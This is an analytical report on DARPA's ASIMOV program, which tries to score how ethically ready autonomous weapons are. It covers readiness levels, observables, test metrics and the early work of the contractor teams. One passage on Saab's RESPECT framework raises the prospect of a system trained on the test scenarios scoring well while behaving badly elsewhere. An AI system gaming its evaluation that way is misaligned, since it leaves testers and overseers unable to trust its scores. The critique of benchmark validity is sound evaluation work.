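# DARPA's ASIMOV program: measuring the ethical readiness of autonomous weapons

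## What is ASIMOV, and who runs and advises it?

ASIMOV (Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values) is a research program of the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research. DARPA opened the program in January 2024 and hired seven teams to find out whether it is possible to quantify how hard it is to act ethically in a given military task and how ready an autonomous weapon is to perform that task. The acronym honors the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov, who gave his fictional robots three ethical laws in 1942 and wrote many stories in which those laws go wrong. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, which tests the safety of robots, is unrelated.

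The US government founded DARPA in 1958, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the agency helped develop the internet, GPS and stealth technology. It mostly pays others to do research. The New Republic puts its core staff at roughly 100 program managers across six technical offices. A program manager typically writes up a problem, invites companies and universities to bid, and signs contracts with the winners, whom DARPA calls performers. One former director estimated that 85 to 90 percent of the agency's projects fail, so DARPA's decision to fund ASIMOV is fairly weak evidence that anyone there expects it to work.

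### The weapons and the rules for them

The Pentagon defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. This includes weapons whose operator is watching and could still stop them. Public debate tends to be about a narrower class of weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American AI policy group ARI, describes a debate centred on weapons that can use lethal force without human supervision. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that no one can agree on what the term means.

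The Department's policy on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it had reissued on 25 January 2023, a year to the day before ASIMOV opened. The directive as it then stood did not ban autonomous weapons, and it did not require a person to approve each shot. It required designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also required realistic testing, and senior officials had to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, once before development and again before fielding. (Some categories were exempt from that review, such as supervised systems that defend a base or ship against incoming missiles.)

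DARPA's solicitation, *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), cites the directive as an example of guidelines that "leave no room for error". That seems to overstate the directive's precision, because it calls for "appropriate" human judgment and a test engineer cannot look up how much is enough. DARPA similarly complained that people had discussed the ethics of autonomy since Asimov's day in qualitative terms, without measurements that a second party could check.

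ASIMOV's task is to turn the Defense Department's five ethical principles for AI into something testable. The department adopted the principles in 2020 and restated them in a strategy document in June 2022. DARPA gave bidders one example for each principle.

| Principle | Attribute | DARPA's example |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible | Exercise care | Operators and the autonomous system take the care that the situation calls for |
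| Equitable | Minimize bias | Developers take deliberate steps against unintended bias when they build, test and deploy the AI |
| Traceable | Transparent method | Developers use methods, data sources and documentation that others can audit |
| Reliable | Testing for safety, security and effectiveness | Engineers provide a way to disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behavior |
| Governable | Fulfill the intended function | Engineers design the system to detect and avoid unintended consequences |

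The examples are uneven. Those for "equitable" and "traceable" concern what developers did long before any battle, so a tester could learn little about either from even a thousand simulated attacks. The off switch is listed under "reliable", although the Department's own wording of the principles puts it under "governable". These flaws matter less because DARPA left the real breakdown of the principles to the contractors, but they give some idea of how much work was needed to turn the five principles into a score.

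The program's other starting point is the "military operational values" in its name. DARPA defines these as the principles, standards or qualities that people consider important and that guide the actions and decisions of military personnel during operations. This definition leaves open whether those values should guide them. Adherence to the commander's intent (the commander's statement of what an operation is for, which subordinates fall back on when the plan fails) is central among these values. DARPA said it started from them because systems in its recent programs had performed better when designers built such values in explicitly. It limited the benchmark to military doctrine, international humanitarian law, rules of engagement and any ethical standards that can be listed.

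### What DARPA promised

When DARPA (2024) announced the contracts that December, it said that ASIMOV does not build weapons or develop autonomous systems or algorithms for them. It also said that the program covers only autonomous weapons, not all autonomous systems, and does not seek qualitative benchmarks. In the solicitation, DARPA had also ruled out writing a formal standard, though it hoped that a later Defense Department program might write one based on ASIMOV's results.

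That leaves a benchmark and a simulator to run it in. The teams DARPA funds generate virtual scenarios of increasing ethical difficulty, run existing algorithms through them and score the results. The intended users are the Department's testers, both those who check a system during development and those who test it under operational conditions before the forces rely on it. DARPA chose weapons because it considers lethal ones the most demanding case for a measure of ethics, and it expects the method to be useful for civilian autonomous systems too.

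Timothy Klausutis of DARPA's Strategic Technology Office runs ASIMOV. DARPA's announcement calls him Dr. T. J. Klausutis, but the trade press uses his first name, as in Jamison (2024), *DARPA Launches Ethics Program for Autonomous Systems*. He is an electrical engineer with a doctorate from Georgia Tech. Before joining DARPA in August 2022, he led research on seekers, the sensors missiles use to find their targets, at the Air Force Research Laboratory's Munitions Directorate, according to DARPA's staff profile, *Timothy Klausutis*. His interests include networked autonomous weapons that work together and automatic target recognition, so he approaches the ethics of these weapons from the developers' side. His old directorate may still be involved, since Keller, in *COVAR to explore ethical use of artificial intelligence (AI) and machine autonomy*, lists it as one of the program's contacts.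 DARPA still listed Klausutis as a program manager in mid-June 2026, and there seems to be no report that he has left.

"We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," Klausutis said in the December announcement. He called the effort "wildly aspirational" and said the problem has "an infinite set of variables". His fallback goal is for the program to help researchers settle on the next questions and speed up a conversation he thinks the country has to have. That goal is easy to meet, because a failed benchmark can start a conversation about as well as a successful one.

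Rebecca Crootof, who teaches at the University of Richmond and was then also a visiting scholar at DARPA, described the aim differently to The New Republic. She said DARPA is not assuming that a computer can capture ethics, and that the program would be useful for giving a firmer answer either way. A working benchmark would show that at least some of the job is possible. Failure would be weaker evidence that it is impossible, since seven teams could fail within two years for many reasons, including ordinary ones like bad simulators.

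### Timeline, money and present status

Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers brief industry on ethics of military artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024) reported on the program on 15 January 2024, before DARPA posted the solicitation on 25 January. DARPA scheduled a proposers' day, a briefing for would-be bidders, for 29 January in Arlington, Virginia. Short abstracts were due on 12 February and full proposals on 28 March. In October, DARPA announced the first winner, CoVar, a company in McLean, Virginia, with an $8 million contract, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Military takes on question of when AI is the right thing*. On 19 December 2024, DARPA named all seven performers, including the arms makers Lockheed Martin and RTX and one university, New South Wales in Australia.

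The program was planned as two 12-month phases. In the first, each team was to break the five principles into testable parts and show that its benchmark could score a range of simulated scenarios. DARPA would then compare the results with numerical targets and merge the best work into one intermediate benchmark. It might also drop some teams or narrow their tasks. The second phase was to add harder scenarios, such as an enemy who feigns protected status, and use field data to check the simulators. Bidders had to price the second phase, but it was an option that DARPA could decline.

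Contracts that began in late 2024 would have finished the first phase in late 2025 and the second around the end of 2026. It is not clear whether the second phase took place. In January 2026, DARPA's web page for the program, *ASIMOV*, still described it in the future tense and mentioned neither a second phase nor an end date. No public information has been found on which teams, if any, DARPA kept for the second year, or on whether the program has closed.

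DARPA set aside $5 million for ASIMOV in 2024 and $22 million for 2025, according to The New Republic. CoVar's $8 million contract would be nearly a third of that total. This weakly suggests that either the other six teams received much less on average, or the contract value includes money for later years, perhaps for the optional phase.

ASIMOV's funding for 2026 has to be traced through larger accounts. *Network-Centric Warfare Technology*, a summary from HigherGov, a company that tracks federal spending, describes the budget line that held DARPA's work on benchmarks for the "ethical readiness" of autonomous military systems. This work is almost certainly ASIMOV, though the summary doesn't name it. The whole line came to $922 million in 2024, so ASIMOV's $5 million would have been about half a percent of it. DARPA moved the line's contents to a new one starting in fiscal 2026, and HigherGov's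 *DARPA Advanced Technology Development* still lists ethical benchmarks there, under a project called Advanced Systems. Forecast International's *DARPA’s Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) gives the request for that project as $445.3 million, which also has to pay for submarine propulsion, missile defense and much else.

In mid-2025, DARPA apparently planned to continue the work for another fiscal year, which would be consistent with a second phase. But a budget request does not mean an option was signed, and ASIMOV's share of the $445 million is unknown.

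### The advisers

DARPA planned for three groups to work alongside the performers. A government team, with members from DARPA, the armed services and the military test community, supplies scenarios and checks the benchmarks independently. The other two give advice.

The first of these is the ELSI group, for ethical, legal and societal implications. In the solicitation DARPA gave it four tasks:

1. It helps define the conditions for the benchmark and judges the ethics of the simulated scenes "from an inherently human point of view".
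2. It advises the performers on ethics while they develop their benchmarks and try them out on open-source algorithms.
3. It helps them break military operational values down into parts.
4. It reviews how ethically the algorithms behaved in each round of tests.

DARPA also wanted the group for "diversity of thought outside military operational values". This partly answers the worry about a descriptive definition, because the group is meant to ask about values that soldiers do not already hold. However, DARPA committed only to reviewing the group's input. A contractor leads the group under a separate agreement, and DARPA said it did not intend to set up a formal federal advisory committee, which would have been legally required to be open about its meetings and membership.

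In its December announcement, DARPA called the group a robust body of diverse stakeholders but did not name any of them. The New Republic describes Crootof only as a visiting scholar at the agency, which is not evidence that she belongs to the group.

The second advisory body, the technical community panel, draws on engineers from the open-source world, who comment on how well the simulators imitate real situations and on which algorithms to test. At least twice a year, each performer has to release its current benchmark to the panel, whose members can run it and try to break it. The solicitation includes no such requirement for the ELSI group. Panel members can also expect an invitation to at least one program event a year. DARPA expected a large fraction of the government team to sit on the panel too. In December 2024, the agency published an email address for people with relevant expertise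 who wanted to keep in touch.

All of this depends on outsiders being able to see the work, and DARPA has made two statements about this that are hard to reconcile. In the announcement, it promised that the work would be public and said it intended the eventual tools to be open to the world. In the solicitation eleven months earlier, it had told bidders that performers would probably need its permission before publishing any results, because the research might reveal how particular military systems perform. Some university subcontractors could be exempt if DARPA accepted that their part was fundamental research. Both statements can be true if DARPA gives permission freely. If it does not, outsiders could learn very little from a sparse public record about how the research has gone.

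## How does DARPA propose to measure ethical readiness?

### The model: readiness levels

ASIMOV's scheme copies the Technology Readiness Levels, a scale that engineers have used for decades. According to NASA, its researcher Stan Sadin devised the first version in 1974. That version had seven levels, which were not formally defined until 1989. The usual version now has nine. At level 1, a technology is little more than a paper study. Around level 4 it works in a laboratory, and at level 9 it has worked in real missions.

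A level saves a buyer from judging every component from scratch. An official deciding whether to fund a new missile whose seeker is at level 4 knows that the seeker has worked on a bench but not in anything like combat. According to GAO's *Technology Readiness Assessment Guide* (2020), a handbook from the US Congress's auditors, a technology should typically reach level 6, and preferably 7, before anyone develops a product around it. If it falls short, the manager can pick a more mature alternative, talk to the users about a looser requirement, or keep developing the technology. Testers can tell from the level what they need to demonstrate next. The scale also allows consistent comparison between different types of technology, which was one of its purposes according to Mankins's NASA white paper, *Technology Readiness Levels* (1995).

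DARPA wanted Autonomy Readiness Levels (ARLs) to do for ethics what Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs) do for technology. The analogy is weaker than it looks because a TRL mostly records the most realistic setting in which someone has shown the technology working, while an ARL would have to describe how well a weapon behaves in a given kind of task. GAO notes that a readiness assessment does not show whether a system can meet its performance goals. People also disagree about whether an attack was ethical more often than engineers disagree about whether a radio works. Even TRLs are only a shorthand that needs expert judgment alongside it, according to MITRE's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*.

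The Defense Department has extended the idea of readiness levels anyway. DARPA cited Manufacturing Readiness Levels, from the 1990s, as a second model. In August 2025 the Department adopted Human Readiness Levels, which rate how ready a system is for people to use safely, according to the Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering's *DoD Adopts Standard for Human Readiness Levels* (2025). The label "autonomy readiness levels" is also older than ASIMOV. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (2022) proposed them for space systems, based on assurance, context, implementation and operations, but not ethics.

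DARPA asked for one worked example of ARLs, for weapons, that others could use as a template, rather than a complete set. Each team had to decide how many levels each of the five principles should have, define those levels, and specify the measurements each one requires. A result might read "Responsible ARL5" or "Equitable ARL8". Because each team defines its own scale, a 5 from one team may not mean the same as a 5 from another.

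### Reference, Instance and Approach

DARPA took three terms from systems engineering (Reference, Instance and Approach) and explained them by comparison with the National Electrical Code, the American rulebook for safe wiring. The whole code corresponds to a full standard for autonomy, which ASIMOV leaves for others to write. The Reference corresponds to the parts of the code that apply to factories, the Instance to specific safety aspects of a factory's wiring, and the Approach to the procedures an electrician uses to deal with them.

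In ASIMOV, the Reference is the benchmark for autonomous weapons. An Instance is one scenario, such as a drone's search for a target on the ground, and an Approach is the algorithm that controls the drone. A team can run several Approaches through the same Instance. The Reference should then measure how ethically difficult the Instance is and how ethically each Approach performed in it. Testers need both measurements because a drone's perfect record of avoiding civilians in an empty desert shows very little about how it would do in a town.

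Unlike an electrician, who picks the factory rules out of an existing electrical code, ASIMOV's teams have to write their equivalent of the factory chapter before the rest of the code exists. They therefore have no larger text to check it against for missing rules.

### From a principle to a measurement

Each team has to break the five principles down into things that a computer can record during a test. In DARPA's scheme, each principle splits into key attributes, which split into values, actions and behaviors. Below these are observables, which are quantities that a tester can read from the scenario or the system. For example, one attribute of "responsible" is "exercise care". Sensors can't record care directly, so a team has to choose observables that indicate it.

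Suppose a drone has orders to destroy a mobile missile launcher and finds what may be one beside a clinic at the edge of a town. DARPA gave bidders a list of possible observables in three groups, and most of them come up in this case:

- **Target sensing:** whether the drone detected the vehicle, whether it identified it as a launcher or as a fuel truck, and whether a message received in flight changed the picture.
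- **Context:** how far away the clinic is, whether it is on the no-strike list (places that forces may not attack), who is nearby, the weather, the angle of attack and the radius of the blast.
- **Engagement reasoning:** the estimate of civilian harm, whether the force is proportionate, what the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow, and whether the drone could break off or move to another target.

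A high score for due care might then require the drone's software to locate the clinic, estimate the harm, compare the attack with other options and keep the ability to abort.

The simulator gives the exact distance to the clinic, but proportionality is a legal judgment. Humanitarian law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage, and no instrument measures military advantage. The decomposition therefore still leaves this hard judgment to be made at the bottom of the tree, where it is listed alongside items like the weather.

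*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) breaks the five principles down into 135 observables for a benchmark from the team led by the company Kitware. Another team could reasonably choose a different set. DARPA asked bidders to discuss how they would weight such measurements when combining them, but it did not set the weights. The weights could determine how far good target identification makes up for a poor estimate of civilian harm.

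### Test ports

Some observables are inside the weapon's software. Two drones might both hold fire near the clinic for different reasons. The first drone's software might recognize the launcher, calculate that the blast would reach the clinic and call off the attack, while the second's might never detect the launcher. Only the first result gives any reason for confidence that the drone would avoid harming another clinic.

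To tell such cases apart, DARPA asked for "test ports", which let a tester read the intermediate steps as well as the final decision. Engineers call a system a white box if they can inspect its workings, a gray box if they can inspect some of them, and a black box if they can see only its inputs and outputs. With a black box, a tester could record only that both drones held fire. DARPA therefore wrote that future autonomous systems may have to be gray boxes at a minimum. But it also asked the teams to define test ports for "future gray and potentially black box algorithms", which may mean that manufacturers would add ports to systems that are now closed.

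The requirement could exclude many weapons. Software with separate modules for detecting objects and estimating harm has natural places for ports. A single neural network that turns camera images directly into steering commands may never calculate an estimate of civilian harm, and a port into it would expose numbers that nobody can interpret. Some manufacturers may also refuse to open their code. The benchmark then could not properly score the systems whose reasoning is hardest to check.

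### Separating ethics from engineering

Test ports also allow evaluators to measure ethical performance independently of technical performance. DARPA wanted to know how weapons reason about difficult engagements, rather than how well their object detectors work. Evaluators can test this by giving the reasoning software perfect information about the scene. If it still orders an attack beside a clinic, faulty object detection cannot be the cause. Diller and colleagues built a switch that can replace the drone's own object detection with correct or deliberately degraded data.

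DARPA's list of observables includes object detection and the accuracy of target identification. These belong on the list because a drone that mistakes a school bus for a launcher will kill children, even if the rest of its software is sound. But the more they count toward the ethical score, the closer that score comes to measuring how good the cameras are. DARPA's examples of what makes a scenario ethically harder are similarly mixed. They include changed rules of engagement and enemy deception, but also reduced communications bandwidth.

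DARPA also hoped for an ethical counterpart to the confusion matrix, the table in which researchers sort a classifier's right and wrong answers. For a program that looks for tanks, the table counts the tanks it found, the tanks it missed, the other objects it labeled as tanks and the other objects it correctly ignored. DARPA wrote that similar methods "may one day" work for ethical decisions, but it did not define the cells. The natural version would start from whether an attack was permissible:

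| | The weapon attacks | The weapon holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| Attack is permissible | True positive | False negative |
| Attack is not permissible | False positive | True negative |

Such a table would count wrongful attacks separately from failures to make permissible ones. If an attack were permissible in 900 of 1,000 scenarios, a weapon that always fired would be right 90 percent of the time, but the table would show its 100 wrongful attacks. However, someone has to label every scenario in advance. This is harder than labeling whether a picture contains a tank, because military lawyers may disagree about whether an attack is permissible, especially in the hard cases that ASIMOV mainly focuses on.

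### What the teams test in each phase

DARPA told the teams to build their simulators from commercial physics engines. The simulators had to produce the visible, infrared, laser-ranging and radar data that a weapon's sensors would receive, connect to the algorithms under test, and run enough scenarios for statistical analysis.

In the first phase, each team would choose its own starting scenarios, such as recognizing particular combatants, and gradually make them harder. DARPA allowed only open-source or other white-box algorithms and did not fund new ones. Probably few developers of open-source drone software have tried to make it weigh civilian harm, so the available algorithms may not test the upper half of an ethical scale.

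The second phase adds dilemmas. One of DARPA's examples is perfidy, which means feigning protected status in order to attack. A weapon that encounters a man with a white flag has to allow for a trick without treating every surrender as one. Other examples include orders to strike near noncombatants or under rules of engagement that have changed.

The government team can also add its own algorithms and run the whole chain itself. DARPA conceded that synthetic data cannot fully reproduce what real sensors pick up, but considered this acceptable because the program is about reasoning. That seems fair up to a point. Field data from the second phase can be used to check whether a simulated truck looks right in infrared, but not whether a simulated decision to attack it was right.

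### Three metrics for the benchmarks

The government team also grades the benchmarks themselves. DARPA set three metrics and gave a worked example of each.

| Metric | DARPA's example | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The Reference accurately measures 800 of 1,000 scenarios, so it scores 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | 30 of 50 similar scenarios get the same scores, so it scores 60% | 68% | 95% |
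| Compactness | A reduced Reference needs 40 inputs where the full one needs 100, so it scores 2.5 | None | Undecided |

Coverage is the share of relevant situations that the Reference can measure "accurately". The "user community" decides which situations are relevant, and DARPA expected more than 100 conditions. DARPA explained "accurately" as "correctly, or without outputting an error". These are very different standards, because a Reference that gave every scenario a wrong score without outputting an error would meet only the second.

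Repeatability is similarly ambiguous. DARPA defined it as the number of times the benchmark returns the correct level, divided by the number of trials. But in its example, a team runs 50 scenarios with minor variations, such as a missing test port or radar in place of infrared, and counts how many get the same scores. Under that method, 50 identical wrong scores would count as 100 percent repeatability.

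The target is demanding as a measure of sameness. The score is a list of five levels, one for each principle. If the whole list has to match and the levels vary independently, each level must stay the same about 99 percent of the time for the list to reach 95 percent. Fifty trials are also too few. Treated as a random sample, 30 out of 50 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 46 to 72 percent, which includes the first-phase target. DARPA's metrics have no margins of error, which is common in the field. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports that Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 papers on AI benchmarks and found that only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The teams could easily run more trials, because a simulator can run thousands.

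A good benchmark should also respond to some small changes. A child walking into the blast radius barely changes the scene but may reverse the right decision. A team therefore has to decide in advance which variations should not affect the score, and that choice is partly ethical.

Compactness measures how far a team can cut the number of inputs while the Reference still works well enough. Fewer inputs would help testers, because each one takes time to collect and may require another test port. DARPA left the teams to agree on a target with the military testers. It also left unclear how much worse a compact Reference may perform. Its definition requires a compact Reference to keep 90 percent of the first phase's Coverage. For a team that had just met the first-phase target of 80 percent, that would be 72 percent of scenarios, yet the second-phase target for Coverage is 95 percent.

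Teams could also cut the wrong inputs. DARPA asked for an "impact factor" for each observable. If a team calculates it by averaging over all scenarios, an observable that matters in one scenario in a hundred, such as the white flag, will look dispensable.

### A benchmark can be repeatable and wrong

A useless benchmark would do very well on all three metrics under the loose readings. Suppose a Reference returns level 3 for every principle in every scenario. Its Coverage is 100 percent because it never outputs an error, its Repeatability is 100 percent because it always gives the same answer, and it needs hardly any inputs. The government team would surely reject it, but could not justify doing so from these metrics. The benchmark fails under the strict readings, but applying them requires someone to know the correct scores.

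Psychologists distinguish reliability, which means getting the same score again, from validity, which means the score reflects what it is supposed to measure. DARPA was right to ask for reliability, because it is necessary. But as *EvalSafetyGap* points out, a benchmark can reproduce the same score and still fail to capture much of what it is meant to measure.

DARPA asked each team to propose the "ground truth", meaning the right answers, as part of its scheme, so a team sets both the test and its correct answers. The government team can find a benchmark's coverage unacceptable, and the ELSI group reviews the algorithms' behavior. These reviews are probably the best protection against a benchmark that is precise but wrong. However, DARPA attached no metric to the ELSI group's review and did not specify what happens if the advisers disagree with a score.

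The people who use the finished tool may also make this choice. According to Diller and colleagues, end users of the Kitware team's benchmark can adjust the tables that convert a scenario's conditions into ethical difficulty. This is useful because different forces operate under different rules, but it also means that two users could rate the same scenario differently, and that a buyer in a hurry could make an easy test look hard.

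*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a procedure from Wallach and colleagues that would help. Researchers first spell out the concept they want to measure, then design the instrument and check it against the concept. ASIMOV's teams take the first step when they break down the principles. But a team could break down "responsible" badly and still build a stable, compact benchmark from the result.

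DARPA could look for such mistakes fairly easily. It could run the same scenarios through every team's benchmark, and if the benchmarks ranked them very differently, most of the rankings would have to be wrong. It could ask military lawyers and experienced commanders to rate the scenarios without seeing the scores. It could also check whether algorithms' ethical scores rise and fall with their detection accuracy, in which case the ethical score would add little. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) is a recent model for this kind of work. It examined 56 AI benchmarks for convergent validity (whether measures of the same thing agree) and discriminant validity (whether measures of different things give different results).

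Even a benchmark that passed these checks could leave out whatever is hard to simulate. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis of 194,955 questions from public AI benchmarks, in which no question covered capabilities such as evading human oversight, while 61.6 percent of the coverage relevant to regulation concerned hallucination. ASIMOV's teams face a similar temptation to favor what is easy to record, such as distances and detection rates, over harder subjects such as developers' efforts against bias, although DARPA did ask for observables from a system's whole life, including its training and maintenance. The three metrics also leave out the operators, whose care is half of DARPA's own example of responsible behavior. A weapon that scores well in simulation could still be used by a tired crew that approves every target it proposes.

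## What have the seven research teams built and found?

Two of the seven teams, led by Kitware and Lockheed Martin, have published papers that explain how their scores work. A third paper, from the University of New South Wales (UNSW), may also belong to the program. Only Kitware's team appears to have reported testing an autonomous system, a single drone in a simulator.

### The teams and their contracts

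The Air Force Research Laboratory awards the contracts on DARPA's behalf. Its list of active contracts, AFRL (2025), gives the value of each one as of 22 September 2025, including all options the government could take up.

| Team | Known leaders and partners | Value with all options |
|---|---|---|
| Kitware | Arslan Basharat; Duality AI, Charles River Analytics, University of Pennsylvania, Shadowbox, David Barnes LLC, Veraitech | $8.26 million |
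| CoVar | Pete Torrione (chief technology officer); Duality AI | $7.00 million |
| Systems & Technology Research (STR) | None found | $6.27 million |
| Lockheed Martin | Ronald Arkin (Georgia Tech), Alan Wagner (Penn State) | $6.18 million |
| UNSW | Deane-Peter Baker; Arizona State University | $5.72 million |
| Saab | Devesh Upadhyay, Christopher Vo; Chuchu Fan and Nicholas Roy (MIT) | $5.04 million |
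| RTX Technology Research Center | None found | $1.00 million |

The RTX contract appears under United Technologies, which merged with Raytheon in 2020 to form what is now RTX. STR's contract is titled "Lethal Intelligent Autonomy" and does not mention ASIMOV, but GovernmentContracts' *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2024) shows an award notice with that title under the ASIMOV solicitation.

The seven contracts total about $39.5 million, well over the $27 million that DARPA set aside for 2024 and 2025. The options probably explain the difference. Kitware (2024) announced a $3.9 million contract, less than half its value on the list, so the announced figure may cover only the first phase. CoVar's $8 million comes from the government's award notice, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which gives $7,995,555. The figure on the later list is exactly $1 million lower, which could be a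 cut or a typing error.

The list gives 31 October 2026 as the completion date for five of the contracts and 14 August 2026 for CoVar's. These dates also seem to include every option DARPA could take up, so they don't show that it paid for a second year. RTX's contract was due to end on 30 November 2025 and probably covered only the first phase.

CoVar is building a test system called GEARS (Gauging Ethical Autonomous Reliable Systems). CoVar (2024) promised "a new mathematics of ethics", in which knowledge graphs (networks of facts and the relations between them) represent a scenario and the commander's intent. The team would then use the graphs to calculate how ethically challenging the scenario is. No paper on GEARS seems to have appeared, so the mathematics can't be judged yet.

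Duality AI supplies its simulator, Falcon, to both CoVar and Kitware (Duality AI, 2025). An error in Falcon could affect both teams' benchmarks, so agreement between them about a drone would be weaker evidence than it looks.

Saab and MIT are developing a framework called RESPECT. A large language model helps generate small changes to a scenario, and testers gradually increase the stress to find where a system's ethical behavior is sensitive. Saab says the approach also helps autonomous systems learn ethically aligned actions. Using a benchmark this way would be a problem, because a system trained on the test scenarios could score well on them and still behave badly elsewhere. RESPECT does not seem to have led to a paper either, and it is unclear whether STR or RTX has published anything.

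### Kitware's REBAR

REBAR (Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness) came out in May 2026. Diller and colleagues credit DARPA without naming ASIMOV, but they work for Kitware and several partners listed in Kitware's contract announcement, so REBAR is almost certainly connected to the program.

They break the five principles down into 43 key attributes, 121 "values, actions and behaviors" and 135 observables. For example, object detection is a key attribute, detecting objects relevant to the task is a behavior under it, and detecting a specific vehicle is an observable under that behavior. An item can count toward several items at the level above, so the scores for the five principles will tend to rise and fall together.

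To create a test, an engineer describes a scene in ordinary English, and a language model converts the description into settings for the Falcon simulator. A phrase containing ranges, such as "[1,2] vehicles [20-40] meters away", produces several versions of the scene. Another program varies the settings further, producing up to tens of thousands of combinations. The drone then flies the mission in Falcon, which logs what the drone detects and decides.

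Each observable has a table that converts the conditions of a scene into a difficulty between 0 and 100. The published example, for detecting vehicles, has four conditions: hours from solar noon, rain, fog and altitude. REBAR uses the lowest rating among the conditions as the observable's difficulty. If rain rates 20 and the other three rate 30 or more, the difficulty is 20.

Diller and colleagues chose this minimum rule so that a successful test would certify a system only up to the easiest condition it faced. This cautious rule has an odd effect at solar noon, which rates 10, the lowest value in the table. A drone that finds a truck at noon through the thickest fog and heaviest rain, from the maximum altitude, gets the same 10 as one that finds it at noon in perfect weather.

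The drone passes or fails each observable. To pass the vehicle test, it has to detect the vehicle in at least half of the camera frames that show it. If it passes, its score is the observable's difficulty, adjusted by up to four points for how far it was from the threshold. If it fails, it receives no score. The score for a key attribute is the lowest score among the observables that the drone passed. REBAR also reports a "confidence", which is the share of observables passed, not a statistical confidence level.

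Diller and colleagues work through an example with three observables, whose difficulties are 30, 50 and 80.

| | Difficulty 30 | Difficulty 50 | Difficulty 80 | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | Pass | Pass | Pass | 30 | 100% |
| Run 2 | Fail | Pass | Pass | 50 | 66.7% |
| Average | | | | 40 | 83.3% |

In run 2 the drone fails the easiest item. That item drops out of the calculation, so the lowest remaining score is 50. With a perfect second run, the drone would have finished with a score of 30 and 100 percent confidence. Failing the item instead raised its score by ten points and lowered the confidence. By the same arithmetic, a drone that passed only the hardest item in both runs would score 80, with 33.3 percent confidence.

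Diller and colleagues acknowledge this effect but defend the method, arguing that it tracks successes and failures separately. That works as long as everyone reads both numbers, but readiness levels are popular largely because an official can read just one. A rule such as "buy nothing below 50" would favor the drone that failed. It would be safer to report the highest difficulty at which a system passes, say, 95 percent of its tests.

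The written formula also doesn't match the example. It defines confidence as the share of an item's immediate parts that have a score. In run 2, both behaviors under the key attribute still have scores, so the formula gives 100 percent. The example's 66.7 percent comes from counting observables. That method is better because the formula would hide the failure.

### The drone test

Diller and colleagues tried REBAR on a simulated quadrotor that searches an area for military assets, such as a mobile radar, and reports them. They generated 215 configurations of the scene, which fell into 12 levels of difficulty. The configurations differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and the number and closeness of civilians.

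The drone was good at classifying enemies, bystanders and other objects, and usually accomplished its mission. But confidence that it would refrain from marking targets near civilian bystanders was low, even in the easier configurations. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This result is useful because a tester who looked only at detection and mission success would have thought the drone was ready. But it isn't surprising. The paper's conditions for engaging a target are a confident detection, views from several angles and a label that stays the same from frame to frame. None of them concerns bystanders, so an engineer could probably have predicted the failure by reading the rules. Catching an obvious flaw is a reasonable first check on a benchmark. A harder check would be whether REBAR correctly ranks several drones that all make some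 allowance for bystanders. So far the team has reported on only one drone.

In this test, the readiness score gave almost no information about the drone. For any item the drone passed, the score was the difficulty the testers had set, plus or minus the adjustment. Nearly all the information about the drone's behavior was in the confidence figures.

Much of the "ethical difficulty" in REBAR is difficulty seeing, which matters ethically but isn't in itself a moral dilemma. All four conditions in the vehicle table affect visibility. Diller and colleagues also describe a five-step scale of "ethical tensions". Their example of the lowest step is a drone looking for an object in an open field on a clear day. At the top step, the drone has to identify the object amid clutter in the rain.

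The drone test did better, because it varied the number and closeness of civilians. But the correct behavior seems to have been the same every time, which was not to mark targets near bystanders. Extra civilians make that rule harder to follow without making it harder to know what is right. The published test didn't include cases where the right choice is itself hard to determine, such as when a commander has to decide whether destroying a radar justifies the likely deaths of three people.

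The paper gives two main limits. Building the decomposition and the software that reads the simulator's logs takes a lot of work from people who understand both robotics and the military task. Simulation also can't measure some things, such as the reliability of a kill switch or the hardware's resistance to tampering. The kill switch is a serious omission because the "governable" principle calls for one.

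### Lockheed Martin's ethics knowledge graph

Lockheed Martin's method starts from the law. *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, an undated paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, describes an "ethics knowledge graph". The paper's contract number matches Lockheed's. The graph starts with the claim that a weapon acts ethically. Nobody can prove this directly, so the team splits it into claims that the weapon follows each of the five principles, and keeps splitting those until a tester can support each one with observable evidence. Engineers call this kind of structured argument an assurance case. One advantage is that a critic can point to the exact step that seems wrong.

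Each principle gets a number for compliance with humanitarian law. A 0 means that the proposed use of the weapon is illegal, and a 1 means that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. Higher numbers represent percentage improvements over that minimum, but the paper doesn't explain what would make one lawful attack, say, 20 percent better than another.

The team can add letters for conduct that goes beyond the law:

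- **A** is for "double intention", a principle from the philosopher Michael Walzer. It requires soldiers to try actively to reduce civilian harm and to accept some cost in doing so. Not intending the harm isn't enough.
- **B** is for honor. An attack can be legal and still dishonorable.
- **C** is for "Jus ad Bellum assurance", which concerns whether a war is just in the first place.
- **D** is for reasoning that helps with difficult choices, such as what to do about armed child soldiers.

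The C may be a mistake, perhaps meant to cover *jus post bellum*, or justice after war. A test of a drone can hardly show whether a war is just, and the paper's discussion of conduct beyond the law includes justice after war, which otherwise has no letter. The paper's example is a legal attack that turns the next generation into enemies.

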